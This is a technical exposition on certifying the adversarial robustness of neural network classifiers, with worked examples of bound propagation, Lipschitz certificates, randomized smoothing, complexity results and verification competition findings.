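This difference matters when reading definitions of certified robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the label is constant within "some set around x", which can differ from input to input. They illustrate this with a two-class linear classifier, whose certified radius is the distance to the boundary. In the one-feature example, this radius is |x − 0.6946|, which is 0.6946 at x = 0 and shrinks to zero at the switch.

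*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a certificate as a radius that depends on the input. It requires the radius to be greater than zero for every input, which is slightly too strong because a point on the decision boundary has no such radius. The paper's own formula divides the confidence margin by a constant, so it gives zero when the two highest scores tie. This exception is harmless in practice because it affects only ties, whereas a claim that one radius works for every input would be wrong throughout the band around the boundary.

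### When the conclusion does not apply

The conclusion does not apply to a constant classifier, or to one that returns only one label on the inputs under consideration, even if it has many decision boundaries elsewhere.

The conclusion can also fail if the inputs come in separate pieces. Suppose that the feature x in the running example can physically lie only between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.7 and 1. The fitted classifier gives label 0 to the whole lower piece and label 1 to the whole upper piece. If neighbourhoods include only inputs that can occur, the classifier is globally robust at every radius below 0.3, the width of the gap. At 0.3 the property fails, because 0.4 and 0.7 are then neighbours.

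A non-constant classifier can be globally robust at radius ε exactly when some input can't be reached from another in steps no longer than ε. The inputs then fall into groups that no such step connects, and a classifier that gives one label to one group and a different label to the rest is globally robust. A gap therefore helps only if it is wider than ε and inputs inside it can't occur. A gap in the training data is not enough, since the running example has no training points between 0.4 and 0.7, but a measurement of 0.5 is still possible.

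The exact condition also covers neighbourhoods defined by particular kinds of change to an image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the direct extension of local robustness for any non-trivial kind of change, because some inputs are close to the boundary. This claim is too broad if it includes their own test that blackens a three-by-three-pixel square at the centre of the image. A classifier that ignores those nine pixels never changes an image's label when they are blackened, and it can still give different labels to different images.

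Their statement does hold for changes in brightness. They cut off values above the valid range, so repeated brightening eventually turns every image completely white. A classifier that never changes its label when an image gets brighter must therefore give every image the same label as the white image.

### Grids of inputs

Digital images do not form a connected set. An 8-bit image, the usual format for photographs, stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, consecutive values are 1/255 apart.

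At an ℓ∞ radius below 1/255, the neighbourhood of an image contains only that image, so every classifier is trivially globally robust. At a radius of exactly 1/255, each value can move up or down by one level. At most 255 such steps lead from any image to any other, because two images differ by at most 255 levels in any value. Any classifier that gives at least two labels must therefore give different labels to two images that a person could hardly tell apart, with no value differing by more than one brightness level.

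So if every 8-bit image is a possible input, no radius makes global robustness both meaningful and achievable for a classifier with more than one label. The same holds for the Euclidean distance, where the smallest possible change also has length 1/255. A chain that changes one value by one level at a time can need up to 783,360 steps for a small colour image, but the proof does not depend on the number of steps. If distance is the number of changed features, the smallest meaningful radius is 1, and 3,072 steps are enough.

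Bisection also works on the grid if each midpoint is rounded down to a whole level. The largest difference between the two images falls from 255 levels to at most 128, then 64, and reaches 1 after eight halvings. Computers also store decimal numbers on a grid, though a very fine one. The theorem about connected sets therefore describes an idealised classifier, but the proof in small steps applies to the real one at any radius no smaller than the grid spacing.

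The two requirements about radii also differ for digital images. Every 8-bit image has some positive radius, for example 0.001, because no other 8-bit image is that close. This is true of any classifier, so it is not evidence of a classifier's quality. Stating the radius in brightness levels is safer for digital images, because readers can then see whether the neighbourhood contains any other images.

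### When only neighbourhoods around the data count

All this assumes that every input in the set matters, but in practice people care about inputs that occur and small changes to them. Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell give a version of the limit for this case in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They define robust error as the probability that, for a randomly drawn example, the classifier gives some input in the example's neighbourhood a label other than the example's true label. If the neighbourhoods around the data together form a connected region, a classifier can have zero robust error only if all the data have the same true label.

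The proof again uses a chain of examples. If the robust error is zero, two examples whose neighbourhoods overlap must have the same true label, because the classifier gives only one label to an input in both neighbourhoods. In a connected region, any two examples are joined by a chain in which each example's neighbourhood overlaps the next one's, so all the true labels are the same.

Training points can be far apart and still have neighbourhoods that join. In the running example, neighbouring training points are up to 0.3 apart, but at a radius of 0.15 their neighbourhoods form one interval from −0.15 to 1.15. At this radius or any larger one, no classifier can be both right and robust at 0.4 and 0.7.

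In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues cleaned and measured, the neighbourhoods of images from different classes don't overlap at the usual radius, so this version of the limit does not rule out zero robust error on those images. It could still apply to the full range of images a system receives in use, which no dataset covers.

Gourdeau and colleagues study strings of bits, where the radius is the number of bits that may change. The failing inputs can range from a small fraction of all strings to all of them. Suppose the correct label is 1 if ten particular bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing one bit can then change the correct label for 11 of every 1,024 strings. For parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, changing any one of those bits changes the label. A classifier that computes parity perfectly therefore has a robust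 error of 100%. If all strings are equally likely, a classifier that always answers "even" has a robust error of only 50%.

This oddity disappears if the classifier has to give each changed string its own true label. But Gourdeau and colleagues show that learning is still impossible in general, even if only one bit may change. In one of their examples, the correct rule copies either the first bit or the second. If the two bits are always equal in the data, no amount of data reveals which rule is correct. Changing one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so any classifier is then wrong under one of them. This limits what one can learn from examples, whereas the limit on global robustness applies even to someone who knows the correct rule.

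### The version of Izza and Marques-Silva

Izza and Marques-Silva state as a formal proposition in their 2023 preprint that no classifier that gives at least two labels to inputs with real-valued features is globally robust, whatever the radius. They credit Leino and colleagues with observing this earlier, but say that nobody had pursued its consequences.

Their proof also uses the straight line between two differently labelled inputs. They pick a point z on the line with one label a little before it and another a little after it, and conclude that the classifier isn't robust at z. They claim that "such a point z must exist" because otherwise the label would be constant along the line. But a changing label guarantees only that some two points on the line have different labels, and the proof doesn't show that two such points lie within ε of each other, as the argument requires. Cutting the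 line into short steps, or repeatedly bisecting it, gives such a pair.

According to a further proposition, there is a single point at which local robustness fails for every radius. The paper says the same arguments prove this, but the proof needs one more step, because those arguments could give a different pair of points for each radius. Repeated bisection solves this by narrowing in on one point. For the running example, the paper gives that point as 0.69459459. With the printed coefficients, the exact boundary is about four billionths higher, so the classifier is locally robust at 0.69459459 with a radius of one billionth, and only the exact boundary point fails at every radius.

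They also searched for violating pairs by computer, using 13 binarised networks, whose neurons output only two values. Eight of the networks classified MNIST digits and five classified CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they wrote constraints requiring two copies of it to receive inputs that were close together and give them different labels. A solver program then searched for inputs that met all the constraints. It found a pair for all 13 networks, both when one feature could change by any amount and when every feature could change by one step of the networks' input grid. The searches took between 0.13 and 158 seconds.

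In the version presented at the ICAART conference in 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva ran a similar test on five ordinary networks with the verification program Marabou. Marabou found pairs for three of the networks at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. On the other two, it reached the one-hour time limit at a radius of 0.1.

These searches confirm what the proof already guarantees and show that a solver can often find violating pairs quickly. They reveal little about how the networks treat real images, because the solver could choose both inputs and neither had to look like a digit or a photograph. The two time-outs are not evidence of robustness. If each of those networks gives at least two labels, it has violating pairs, and bisection between any two differently labelled images would find one at a radius of 0.1 after four halvings.

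### Is it misguided to certify robustness?

Izza and Marques-Silva drew much stronger conclusions from their propositions. In the preprint they called efforts to deliver local robustness "misguided" and robustness certification futile. They singled out VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which programs verify neural networks on examples sampled from existing datasets, and called any result there that shows a network to be robust "necessarily incorrect". They softened some of this in the 2025 version, where they describe the usual experiments as inconclusive, say that certification "can be ineffective", and no longer call the efforts misguided. But they still say that results showing networks to be robust are necessarily incorrect.

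The proposition establishes that local robustness fails at some inputs, but not whether it holds at a particular input. For example, the one-feature classifier is locally robust at the training point 1.0 with a radius of 0.3, because it gives label 1 to every input from 0.7 to 1.3, even though it is not locally robust at 0.6946.

The dispute is partly about the phrase "the classifier is locally robust", which is incomplete without an input and a radius. Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and either establishes robustness for that combination or gives an inconclusive result. A positive answer is correct if there is no counterexample within that radius of the input. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that success at selected inputs does not establish robustness at all inputs, but this doesn't refute the results at the selected inputs.

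*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) illustrates this with test cases that are close to a boundary and still robust. The boundary is the set of points where a known polynomial equals zero. The method picks a point on the boundary and places an example nearby, so that the point lies just outside the example's neighbourhood. Another part of the boundary could still enter the neighbourhood, so the method then searches the neighbourhood for points where the polynomial is zero or nearly zero, and discards the example if it finds any. If the polynomial has no zero in the neighbourhood, it can't change sign there, so every input in the neighbourhood gets the same label. The search is numerical and could in principle miss a zero.

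Izza and Marques-Silva themselves rely on local results in the second half of their paper, where they recommend using robustness programs to explain a classifier's decisions. One kind of explanation is a set of features that guarantees the label at an example as long as these features keep their values and the rest of the input stays within ε. To find such a set, their algorithm frees one feature at a time and runs a robustness program to search for a counterexample. If the program finds one, the algorithm fixes that feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. A result of no counterexample is a claim of local robustness, restricted to changes in the free features. If all such claims had to be false, the explanations would be wrong too.

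Their reading of Cohen and colleagues' definition is also too strict. Their formula uses one radius for all inputs, although the original wording allows a different set around each input. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that their classifiers were robust everywhere at a fixed radius, as their results show. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported correct and certified labels for only 49% of the test images they evaluated at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

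A weaker form of the criticism still holds. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification but concede that the literature often leaves unclear what it guarantees beyond the individual example. They answer that, under an assumption about how far apart the classes are, the share of inputs in a population that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy when someone changes those inputs by up to ε. This bound can hold even though the classifier isn't robust at some inputs, so the impossibility proof doesn't affect it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of security risks when users expect too much from claims of "guaranteed" robustness. They call for better ways to evaluate and present certificates, which is more proportionate than giving them up.

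Izza and Marques-Silva's best objection is that checking robustness only on a fixed test set defeats the purpose of machine learning, since the classifier is meant for new inputs. If the features are real-valued, a certificate covers infinitely many inputs around its example, but new inputs rarely fall among them. For example, two pictures of the same motionless scene from the noisy camera described earlier will almost always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one value, so a certificate for the first picture at that radius doesn't cover the second.

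We can draw conclusions about new pictures only by assuming that they statistically resemble the tested ones. Izza and Marques-Silva object that developers infer this resemblance from a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, that an unlikely input can still occur, and that the inputs can change over time.

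## Checking the property at one example

Any argument from tested examples to new inputs depends on the individual checks being correct. To check one example, a program must determine whether any input in the neighbourhood gets a different label. If it finds such an input, called a counterexample, the classifier is not locally robust there at that radius. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the proof is a certificate. If it does neither, the example is undecided, and the classifier may or may not be robust there.

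Programs usually start with the methods that need the least computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal program called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove that there is none by calculating bounds on the scores, and returns "unknown" if both attempts fail. More powerful programs then split the undecided problems into smaller cases.

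### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two labels, A and B. The score of A minus the score of B is

s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.1

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has two neurons, each applying a ReLU. It returns A if s is positive and B if s is negative.

At the example (0.6, 0.2), the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0.2, so s = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the label is A. When the label is A, s is the confidence margin. With the ℓ∞ distance, the neighbourhood is a square that extends ε in each direction from the example. The network is locally robust if s stays positive throughout that square.

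### Searching for a counterexample

Most searches use the gradient to find the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Projected gradient descent, a common method, takes a small step in that direction, moves the input back into the neighbourhood if the step took it outside, and repeats. At (0.6, 0.2) both neurons are active (their ReLU inputs are positive), so the formula simplifies to s = 0.7 − 2x₂. The search therefore raises x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. At ε = 0.2 it reaches (0.6, 0.4), where s = 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1. The label there is B, so this input is a counterexample.

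At ε = 0.1, the same search stops at (0.6, 0.3), where s = 0.1. This is the lowest value of s in the square, but the search can't prove that, so the verdict so far is "undecided".

A search can miss a counterexample even in this tiny network. At the example (0.1, 0.3), both neurons output 0 and s is 0.1. Small changes to the input leave s at 0.1, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there doesn't move. But at ε = 0.2, (0.3, 0.5) is a counterexample, with s = −0.1. Restarting from random points in the square helps, because the gradient leads to a counterexample from about one in eight of them. Twenty random starts therefore find one about 93% of the time.

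Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that new attacks have often defeated defences that seemed successful when their developers published them. A failed search for an adversarial example is therefore only as informative as the search was thorough, and anyone reporting one should state the method, the number of steps and the number of starting points.

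Good searches can still estimate the distance to the boundary quite accurately. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the closest counterexample that any of them found. On average, its distance was between 2.04% and 4.65% greater than the true distance. Attacks can't underestimate the distance, because no counterexample is closer than the boundary. If the closest one they find is at distance 0.103, the true distance is probably near 0.10, but this doesn't certify a radius of 0.09. It also isn't clear how accurate the estimates are for large networks, since measuring the error requires the exact distance, which is hard to compute for them.

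### Random noise as a search

The simplest search draws random inputs from the neighbourhood. This works well in the two-feature network, where one eighth of the square with ε = 0.2 around (0.6, 0.2) gets label B. With thousands of features, it can fail almost completely.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how badly it fails for a flat boundary. Suppose that the boundary is at a Euclidean distance d from an example with n features, and that one draws inputs uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the example, where δ is at least d. The probability that such an input lies across the boundary is at most

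½ (1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2)

If the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, this limit is 0.375 for two features and below 10⁻⁴⁹ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The limit falls because only movement straight towards the boundary helps to cross it, and in many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to that direction.

The team also tested real networks. They trained one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10 and used a gradient-based attack to look for counterexamples. In the typical pair, the attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack:

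| Radius of the random changes, relative to the attack | Images mislabelled at least once in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94% of the images for ResNet50, a standard network. Random changes up to ten times as long affected only 2.5% of those images.

The formula overstates the difficulty for CIFAR-10. For a random change ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, it gives at most about a one in ten million chance of crossing. At that rate 2,000 tries should almost never succeed, but they succeeded for two images in five. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may not have found the closest counterexample, either of which could explain the difference. Even so, when the noise was twice as long as the attack, the noise test found no counterexample for more than 99.8% of the images known to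 have one.

### Bounds on the margin

A proof has to cover every input in the neighbourhood at once. Interval arithmetic does this by calculating the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. For ε = 0.1 in the worked network, the steps are:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the first neuron's output does too.
3. x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between 0 and 0.4, so the second neuron's output does too.
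4. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1.

A positive bound would have proved the property, but this one is negative, so the example remains undecided. No input in the square produces this bound, so it isn't a counterexample. The first neuron reaches its lowest value only when x₁ is 0.5, and the second its highest only when x₁ is 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could have different inputs.

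Linear bound propagation is more precise because it keeps formulas in terms of the inputs for as long as possible. At ε = 0.1, neither neuron's input can be negative, so the formula s = 0.7 − 2x₂ holds throughout the square. The lowest value of s there is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which proves that the network is locally robust at this radius.

At ε = 0.14, the input to the second neuron ranges from −0.08 to 0.48. The neuron is unstable, meaning its ReLU is active for some inputs in the square and inactive for others, so no single linear formula describes its output. Linear bound propagation replaces this output with a straight line that rises from zero at −0.08 to 0.48 at 0.48 and is never below the true output. This gives a lower bound of −0.02 on the margin, so the method can't determine whether the property holds at this example. The bound can be lower than the true minimum because the margin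 subtracts the second neuron's output, which the line overestimates for most inputs.

These errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report that methods based on such approximations commonly fail more often on deeper networks or at larger radii. Researchers call these methods incomplete because they leave some robust examples undecided however long they run.

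### Splitting into cases

A complete method can settle every example if it has enough time. The simplest way is to treat each unstable neuron as two cases. At ε = 0.14, there are two cases for the second neuron:

- **It is active.** Then s = 0.7 − 2x₂, and since x₂ is at most 0.34, s is at least 0.02.
- **It is inactive.** Then x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.6 and s = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. Since x₁ is at least 0.46, x₂ is at most 0.14, so s is at least 0.42.

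The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at this radius. At ε = 0.2, the active case contains the counterexample (0.6, 0.4). The margin first reaches zero when x₂ is 0.35, so the distance to the boundary is exactly 0.15.

With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Practical programs therefore calculate bounds for each case before splitting it further, and drop the case if the bounds prove it contains no counterexample. This method is called branch and bound.

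Tjeng and colleagues give the problem to a general-purpose solver instead. They write it as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, they describe its output y with four constraints and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a is 1, the constraints force y to equal z, and when a is 0, they force y to be 0. The solver looks for an input in the neighbourhood that satisfies all the constraints and gives another class a higher score. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the network is robust at this example. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve, but it allows the same overestimates as the straight line above.

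This was practical on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of the ReLUs were stable and needed no switch. For one MNIST classifier trained for robustness, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others. Each image took about 3.5 seconds on average, and nearly all of that time went to calculating bounds for the neurons. When they calculated bounds that held for all valid images rather than just those in the neighbourhood, the average rose to 58 seconds.

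A complete method can also measure the distance to the boundary by bisection. In the worked network, the property holds at radius 0.1 and fails at 0.2, so the distance lies between them, and checking radii in between narrows the range.

### The Lipschitz certificate

We can also compute a radius directly, without choosing one in advance. If the confidence margin is 0.3 and can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of distance, it can't reach zero within a distance of 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. In general, the certified radius is the confidence margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. An upper limit on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz constant.

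The rate of 4 comes from bounding the change at each layer of the worked network. If both features change by at most ε, then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 each change by at most 2ε. ReLU never magnifies a change, so each neuron's output also changes by at most 2ε. The margin is the difference between the two outputs, so it changes by at most 4ε.

The true limit is lower, because the two neurons can't both lower the margin at their maximum rates at the same time. When both are active, s = 0.7 − 2x₂. When only the first is active, s = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, and when only the second is active, s = 0.7 − x₁ − x₂. In each case, s changes by at most 2ε. With a rate of 2, the certificate is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, the exact distance to the boundary. The two match only when the margin falls at its fastest rate all the way to the boundary, which it happens to do here.

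For (0.6, 0.2), the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Radii it can prove |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | below 0.075 |
| Lipschitz certificate, layer by layer | below 0.075 |
| Linear bounds | below about 0.133 |
| Splitting into cases | below 0.15 |
| Lipschitz certificate, exact rate | below 0.15 |

For any number of classes, Brau and colleagues certify a radius equal to the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores under the Euclidean distance. The factor √2 is needed because one score can fall while another rises.

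Multiplying the limits of the individual layers is easy, but in an ordinary network the product is usually far too large. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a product of roughly 790,000 for AlexNet. At that value, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only about 0.000009, which is correct but too small to be useful.

Developers can get useful certificates by building the network from layers that never magnify a change, so that L is at most 1, and training it to produce large margins. A margin of 0.5 then certifies a Euclidean radius of about 0.35. Calculating the certificate takes a single run of the network, so a system can do it for every input it receives. A complete method would be far too slow for this. But the developer has to accept these restrictions on the network from the start.

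### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the method behind the certificates of Cohen and colleagues, builds a new classifier from the original one without requiring any knowledge of how the original works. To label an input, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every feature.

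Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is greater than 0.5, the smoothed classifier keeps its label at every input within a Euclidean distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

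| p | Radius for σ = 0.25 | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 |

One proof works like the Lipschitz certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin and 1/σ as the rate. Moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, whatever the original classifier is. The label stays the same as long as p is above 0.5, which is when Φ⁻¹(p) is above 0.

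The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original. Suppose the one-feature classifier from earlier is altered to return 0 for inputs between 0.990 and 0.991. The altered classifier then has a counterexample only 0.009 away from the training point 1.0. With σ = 0.1, about 99.5% of the noisy copies of that point still get label 1, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.26 there. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the original has no guarantee for the installed classifier.

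In practice nobody knows p exactly. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to run the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and calculate a lower bound on p that has at most probability α of being wrong. This bound limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.993, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.23. Raising the radius to about 1.91 takes 100,000 unanimous copies, 100 times as many. Labelling an input without certifying it takes less computation, but still about 100 runs in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

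A larger σ makes larger certified radii possible, but the added noise also hides the content of the image, so the classifier gets more images wrong. Sun and colleagues found that the best σ varies considerably from image to image, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. The label is then guaranteed only where the choice of σ also stays the same. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. Choosing σ this way increases the computation by about 60%. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, their method certified 15% to 20% more images than earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input.

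Sutton and colleagues argue that their result about random noise also counts against methods that use noise to certify robustness. This objection doesn't apply to the smoothing certificate, because the certificate doesn't depend on finding a rare counterexample by chance. The noise in smoothing is also much larger than the radius it certifies. With σ = 0.5 and 3,072 features, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of about 28. At the same σ, if a flat boundary is at a distance of 1 from the input, about 2.3% of the noisy copies cross it, regardless of the number of features.

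### How hard the problem can get

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample within a given radius is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can decide in a reasonable time whether one exists for every network and example. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method.

The proof encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks. For a formula with true-or-false variables, such as "(a or not b or c) and (b or not c or d)", one can build a network that changes its label exactly when the input represents values that make the formula true. A program that could quickly find counterexamples in every network could then quickly decide whether each such formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.

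Proving that an example is robust is the complementary problem, and it is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the classifier. In general, no similarly short and easily checked evidence of robustness is known, and a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

Marro and Lombardi also show that finding weights that make a network robust is probably harder still, even for a single example. Each candidate set of weights raises a new verification problem, because every input in the neighbourhood must get the same label. They suggest that this explains why attackers have so often defeated new defences. That is plausible, but the theorem is about the worst case and relies on specially constructed networks. It doesn't establish that ordinary trained networks are this hard, and some are not, since Tjeng and colleagues needed only a few seconds per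 image.

### Rounding errors and faulty programs

Most proofs treat a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round. At the input (0.6, 0.35), the worked network's margin is exactly 0. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, subtracting the second neuron's output from the first and then adding 0.1 gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, while adding 0.1 before subtracting gives 0. Near the boundary, the label can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, which can vary between machines and software libraries.

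VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. The organisers had previously accepted counterexamples that met the stated limits to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers correct, because one program could prove that the neighbourhood contained no counterexample while another gave one slightly outside it. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another program's proof. They admit this is a compromise, since results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

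Verification programs can also contain bugs. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems in advance, so if two programs disagree, the one that claims to have a counterexample has to produce it. A wrong answer costs 150 points, fifteen times what a correct one earns. But if no program finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed. Two sets of test problems address this weakness:

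- SoundnessBench contains some problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are difficult for gradient searches to find.
- SAT ReLU contains 100 small networks that encode logical formulas, half of which have a solution and half of which don't. The right answers are therefore known.

Some programs report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, samples the neighbourhood, searches for the extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if those extremes satisfy it. Its developer acknowledges that these results are not sound, since the search may miss the true extremes. Another program, vibecheck, took second place although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its ranking suggests that its answers are usually correct, but doesn't prove that its code is free of errors. A certificate from any of these programs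 is only as reliable as the program, whereas anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the classifier.

### What verification programs can handle

The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 3,618 problems, not all of which were about local robustness. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Some of the test networks were:

| Test set | Adjustable numbers in each network | Problems | Time limit per problem |
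|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | about 20 minutes on average |

Programs attempt problems of these sizes but don't necessarily solve all of them. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves far fewer inputs to consider. The vision transformers are small because their type of layer is hard to bound. Their test set uses a reduced number of layers and a radius of only 1/255, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

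A program's success rate in the competition does not estimate its success on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100, the developers removed images that a simple bounding method could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants had to finalise their programs' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which makes it harder to tune a program to particular problems.

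Another set of results from the 2026 report covers complete test sets. Its author ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994, or about 5%, ended without a verdict. The share varied considerably between networks:

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Correct and proved robust | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
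| CIFAR-10, standard width, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network is correct and robust on somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61% of images, and the standard network on between 66.04% and 72.62%. These results don't determine which network is more robust, because the standard network is ahead if timeouts count as failures and the wide one is ahead if they count as passes.

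Since developers usually check many examples, some recent work saves time by checking several together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's program, BaVerLy, groups images that have the same label and activate similar neurons. It analyses each neighbourhood separately through the first layers and then covers the group with one larger region. If it proves that every point in this region gets the same label, it has certified every example in the group. Otherwise it removes an example that may not be robust, checks it separately, and continues with the rest.

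Joining the neighbourhoods at the input would work badly because even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a region covering both neighbourhoods would contain many irrelevant images. In later layers, images of the same class tend to be closer together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the examples one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. Each verdict still applies to an individual neighbourhood, so the method doesn't certify any input outside those neighbourhoods.

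Neighbourhoods that allow changes to a few pixels require a different approach. If up to four of a digit's 784 pixels may take any value, there are more than 15 billion sets of pixels to consider. Calculating bounds for the smallest box that contains all the resulting images can't prove robustness, because any single pixel may take any value. The box therefore contains every possible image, and no classifier that assigns more than one label is constant on it.

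Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, avoid this by calculating bounds that depend on the number of changed pixels. For a linear score, they calculate how much each pixel could lower it and add up only the four largest reductions, instead of all 784. This gives the score's exact minimum, and programs can use it as one step in bounding a whole network. The new bounds made CoVerD, an existing complete verifier for such changes, between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest test problems.

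## How many inputs lie close to the boundary

The impossibility proof shows that a classifier is not robust at some inputs, but it doesn't establish how many. It holds whether a system receives such inputs rarely or constantly. Their practical importance depends on the probability that an input falls within ε of the decision boundary.

### Splitting robust error in two

Robust error, as defined earlier, covers two kinds of example. Either the classifier gives the example a label other than its true label, y, or it is right but a change of at most ε can flip its answer. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

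robust error = P(F(x) ≠ y) + P(F(x) = y, but F(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x)

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can flip. These inputs all lie within ε of the boundary, so the probability that an input is that close is an upper limit on the second term. This probability is usually a little higher than the term itself, because some inputs near the boundary are already misclassified. Published tables mostly give one minus the sum of the two terms. This is robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that the classifier is both right and robust at an example.

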